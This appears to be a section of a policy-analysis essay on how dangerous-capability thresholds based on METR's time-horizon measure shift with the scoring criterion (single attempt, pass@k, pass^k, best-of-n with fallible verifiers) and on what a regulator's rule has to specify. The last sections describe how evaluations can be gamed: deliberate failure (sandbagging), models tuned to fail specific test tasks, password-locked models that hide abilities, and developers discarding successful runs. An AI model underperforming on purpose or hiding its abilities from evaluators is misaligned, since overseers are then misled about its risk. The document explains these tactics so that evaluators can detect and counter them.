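Public models have since passed the 1-hour mark on METR's later measure, the 50% time horizon. This differs from the earlier measure, but the two would be close for the example agent, which succeeds half the time on tasks that typically take a person two hours. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and still judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessors, which shows how cautious the 1-hour bound was. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude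 Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally because the test had few very long tasks. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured on newer tasks is well past all three thresholds.

A regulator that changes the criterion also has to change the threshold. For example, a much weaker agent that succeeds on 90%, 60%, 15% and 2% of tasks at levels 0 to 3, and on none above, has a single-attempt score of 10 minutes but a pass@10 score of 63 minutes. METR chose its 1-hour threshold for a score that averages runs, and already thought it very conservative. Applying the same threshold to pass@10 would make it stricter still, and this agent would exceed it too.

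### If tasks at the same level are not equally hard

The results in the table depend mostly on the assumption that every task at a level is equally hard. For a given average success rate, equal difficulty produces the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k, so for this profile 10.5 hours is the upper limit under pass@k and 10 minutes is the lower limit under pass^k.

At the opposite end, the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, like agent A earlier, and all four criteria give 1.7 hours. (Best-of-10 loses only the one case in ten billion in which the verifier rejects ten correct attempts in a row.)

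In intermediate cases, a given share of tasks at each level have mixed results, each with the level's average success rate. The agent always solves or always fails the rest, in proportions that leave the average unchanged. As the share of mixed tasks grows from 0 to 100%, each criterion's L moves in a straight line from 3.34 to its value in the first table.

| Share of tasks with mixed results | Single attempt | Pass@10 | Pass^10 | Best-of-10 |
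|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.7 hours | 10.5 hours | 10 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| Half | 1.7 hours | 4.2 hours | 32 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| A third | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours | 47 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| None | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |

The third row is probably the closest to real agents. METR found mixed results on about a third of tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, and Bjarnason and colleagues' data on software issues also support this. Their agent running Devstral-2 on a minimal scaffold had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass@5 of 76.2%. If every issue had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been 99.4%, so retries gave about 35% of the improvement that the equal-difficulty assumption predicts. The figure was also about 35% for their agent based on DeepSWE-preview. The assumption's error varied more between the two agents on pass^5, where Devstral-2 showed 27% of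 the predicted drop and DeepSWE-preview 56%.

With a third of tasks mixed, no criterion puts the example agent above the 4-hour line, and the only remaining disagreement is whether pass^10 puts it below 1 hour. The highest score is 4 times the lowest, instead of 64 times, while the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom. For a model with a long horizon, measurement uncertainty may therefore matter more than the choice of criterion.

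An evaluator can find out which row applies by counting the tasks an agent passed on none, some or all of its attempts. *Bank-World* reports these counts for each agent, using 25 tasks and eight attempts at each. The number of tasks passed on only some attempts shows how much results can differ between the criteria. These tasks are also the ones to check first for faults, because METR, in its guidelines on drawing out a model's full ability, treats very different results on the same task as a warning sign. For example, the instructions might have two reasonable readings, or the task might sometimes crash.

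### How much the number of attempts and the verifier matter

The next table again assumes equal difficulty, where the criteria differ most, and varies the number of attempts and the verifier's false positive rate. The verifier still accepts 90% of correct attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Pass@k | Pass^k | Best-of-n, f = 1% | Best-of-n, f = 5% | Best-of-n, f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.1 hours |
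| 3 | 5.2 hours | 31 minutes | 4.5 hours | 4.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | 7.2 hours | 18 minutes | 6.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 10 | 10.5 hours | 10 minutes | 9.4 hours | 7.8 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 20 | 14.4 hours | 6 minutes | 12.6 hours | 9.3 hours | 4.8 hours |
| No limit | 17.1 hours | 4 minutes | 14.7 hours | 9.8 hours | 4.8 hours |

At the 1-hour line, the verdict depends on whether the rule requires repeated success, not on the verifier or the number of retries. The agent is above the line with one attempt and stays above it with retries under any of these verifiers. Requiring just two successes in a row lowers its score to 47 minutes.

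Whether the agent reaches 4 hours depends on both the number of attempts and the verifier's false positive rate. With a false positive rate of 20%, the agent passes 4 hours with five attempts and falls a few seconds short with four. With a rate of 5%, three attempts are enough. If the verifier accepts more than about 27% of wrong attempts, the agent can't reach 4 hours however often it tries.

Whether the agent reaches the 8-hour threshold depends on the quality of the verifier. If the verifier has a 20% false positive rate, the agent can't get past 4.8 hours, however many attempts it makes. The rate has to be below about 8% for the agent to reach 8 hours at all, and at 5% the agent needs eleven attempts. Under pass@k, it reaches 8 hours at k = 7, so a regulator who chose six attempts would classify the same agent differently from one who chose seven.

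A regulator should be wary of assuming a good verifier for long tasks. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined a language model's scores for agents' runs on 36 command-line tasks, each with five runs that included both successes and failures. The median gap in scores within a task was only 0.049, and the gap was below 0.02 for 14 tasks. With gaps this small, slightly changing the acceptance threshold could let through many wrong attempts or reject many correct ones. The verifier may also do worse on harder tasks. If its false positive rate were 50% at level 4 and 20% at all other levels, the example agent's best-of-10 score would fall from 4.7 to 3.8 hours, below the second line.

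The pass^k column is less precise than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. The fall from 31 minutes to 10 as k goes from 3 to 10 may therefore indicate little about ability, but the gap between the 1-hour and 8-hour lines is a real difference in difficulty.

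### Rare successes at the top of the scale

Pass@k is also very sensitive to whether a success rate recorded as zero is really zero. METR's suite had only one or two tasks in each of the top two levels. If an agent had a 1% success rate at level 5 and an evaluator ran two tasks six times each, she would record a zero 89% of the time.

Correcting this mistake by adding the missing 1% would raise the example agent's single-attempt score by only about a minute and a half, but it would raise the pass@10 score from 10.5 to 12.0 hours and the pass@50 score from 16.9 to 29.3 hours.

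The problem is worst in METR's fourth example profile, where an agent succeeds on 70% of level 1 tasks and declines slowly to 20% at level 6, where tasks take a person a month. Its single-attempt score is 2.8 hours, and its pass@10 score would be 224 hours. METR warns that such a profile probably misrepresents the agent's ability, because an agent that fails 30% of tasks that take a few minutes shouldn't complete month-long ones. METR's guidelines on drawing out ability suggest that successes on very hard tasks may come from lucky guesses. Averaging limits the effect of a lucky guess, but pass@10 counts it almost as much as dependable success.

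### What a rule has to state

A threshold stated only in hours leaves most of the result undecided, so a rule also has to specify who chooses among the attempts. If the threat is a thief who runs a stolen model without anyone checking its work, the single-attempt score of 1.7 hours may be right. If the thief has a reliable test for success, the figure is closer to 10.5 hours. The rule should also identify the verifier, since "an automated check" could mean either the 1% column or the 20% column.

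The number of attempts should be stated together with a budget. METR's protocol gives each run computing power worth at least twice what a person would cost for the same task, so ten full attempts could cost 20 times as much as the person. METR accepted that an agent this expensive might still be worrying, but thought the limit ruled out most threats in which agents have to compete economically with people. A state attacking a power grid might pay 20 times the human cost, but an agent that has to earn the money for its own servers could not. Stopping early saves some of the expense. With the 20% verifier, the agent makes about 3.5 attempts per task at level 4 instead of ten.

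The damage from failed attempts can matter as much as their price. Suppose success is always obvious, but each failure has a 20% chance of ruining the task for good. The score within ten attempts then falls from 10.5 hours to 5.0. The score is the same if failures do no damage but the verifier accepts 20% of wrong attempts along with every correct one, because a false acceptance and a ruined task both end the search without a success.

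H also doesn't distinguish a wrong submission from no submission. On level 4 tasks, best-of-10 submits correct work 32% of the time, wrong work 64% of the time and nothing 4% of the time. On level 5 tasks, which the agent never completes, the verifier still approves an attempt 89% of the time. This is better than submitting a single unchecked attempt, which would be wrong 90% of the time at level 4. But a deployer who trusted the verifier's approval would still accept wrong work on two-thirds of the day-long level 4 tasks for which she received a result.

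A rule for a day-long data-cleaning task might allow up to five attempts within a total budget of ten times the human cost, with a named model choosing among the attempts and no help from a person. It might also subtract points for wrong submissions.

Finally, the regulator has to decide which mistake would be worse. Pass@k is the cautious choice if the main fear is missing a dangerous agent, provided k is a number of attempts that a real attacker could make. A regulator more worried about burdening harmless models would prefer the single-attempt score. METR's rule for reruns deals with chance, but METR expected most of the uncertainty to be about whether the line was in the right place. For this agent, that depends heavily on the criterion, and more runs can't settle it.

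### One criterion for every task, or one for each kind

A regulator could apply the same criterion to every task or match the criterion to how easily a deployer can check the result. METR's Level 4 examples show the appeal of matching. One is building a strong board-game program, which anyone can test by having it play. Another is removing inexact duplicates from a large dataset, which is much harder to check. Pass@10 is reasonable for the game program if failed versions do no harm, because the task then meets the three conditions for using pass@10. For the dataset, the single-attempt rate better describes what a deployer would get.

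If half the tasks at every level are checkable in this sense, and the regulator uses pass@10 for those and single attempts for the rest, the example agent scores 4.2 hours. This score describes the agent's usefulness better than 1.7 or 10.5 hours, but it depends on who sorts the tasks. The score passes 4 hours when 47% of tasks count as checkable and 8 hours when 85% do. With 20 tasks at each level, reclassifying one task per level from checkable to uncheckable would lower the score from 4.2 to 3.9 hours. A developer could probably argue plausibly for that change, since few tests are perfect.

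A single fixed criterion avoids these arguments. METR wanted a test that a developer could specify in advance and an outsider could audit, with as few judgment calls as possible by a small group, and a fixed criterion meets that aim more easily. But it will give wrong results for some tasks, in a known direction. Single attempts will understate what an attacker can do when success is obvious, and pass@10 will overstate what an agent can do when success isn't obvious.

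A fixed pass@10 rule can also miss large improvements. If the example agent's success rate at level 3 rose from 50% to 80%, its single-attempt score would rise from 1.7 to 2.6 hours, but its pass@10 score would stay at 10.5 hours. Similarly, Milletarì and Kundu's model trained on business tasks was clearly better than its base model on single attempts, but its lead was no longer statistically significant by k = 5. A regulator relying on pass@10 alone might not notice that an agent had become dependable enough to use unsupervised.

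Pass@10 is much harder to lower by deliberate failure, though. To bring the example agent below the 1-hour line on single attempts, a developer would have to make it fail at random on about 12% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. To do the same on pass@10, the developer would have to make it fail on about 85% of them. This protection disappears if the model fails the same tasks every time. METR's guidelines mention that a developer might adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of its abilities, and recommend that evaluators try to draw those abilities out. They also suggest trying the procedure for doing so on a "password-locked" model, one that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

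Discarding runs is a more ordinary way to influence the result. Suppose an agent completes a day-long task once in ten attempts, and the developer throws out the successful run because of a supposed software fault. The single-attempt rate falls from 10% to zero, and pass@10 falls from 100% to zero. METR's guidelines say that excluding or repeating runs at researchers' discretion should never lower the total score, and that a significantly lower score afterwards is evidence of gaming. Evaluators should apply this rule especially strictly when they use pass@k.

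A matched rule is harder to game if someone other than the developer sorts the tasks and names the verifiers before testing begins. The evaluator can publish the number of successes and attempts for each task, so that anyone who disagrees with the sorting can recalculate the score. The rule would require more runs than METR now makes, because estimating pass@10 would take nearly 1,700 runs per model, and METR's six runs per task come to about 1,000.
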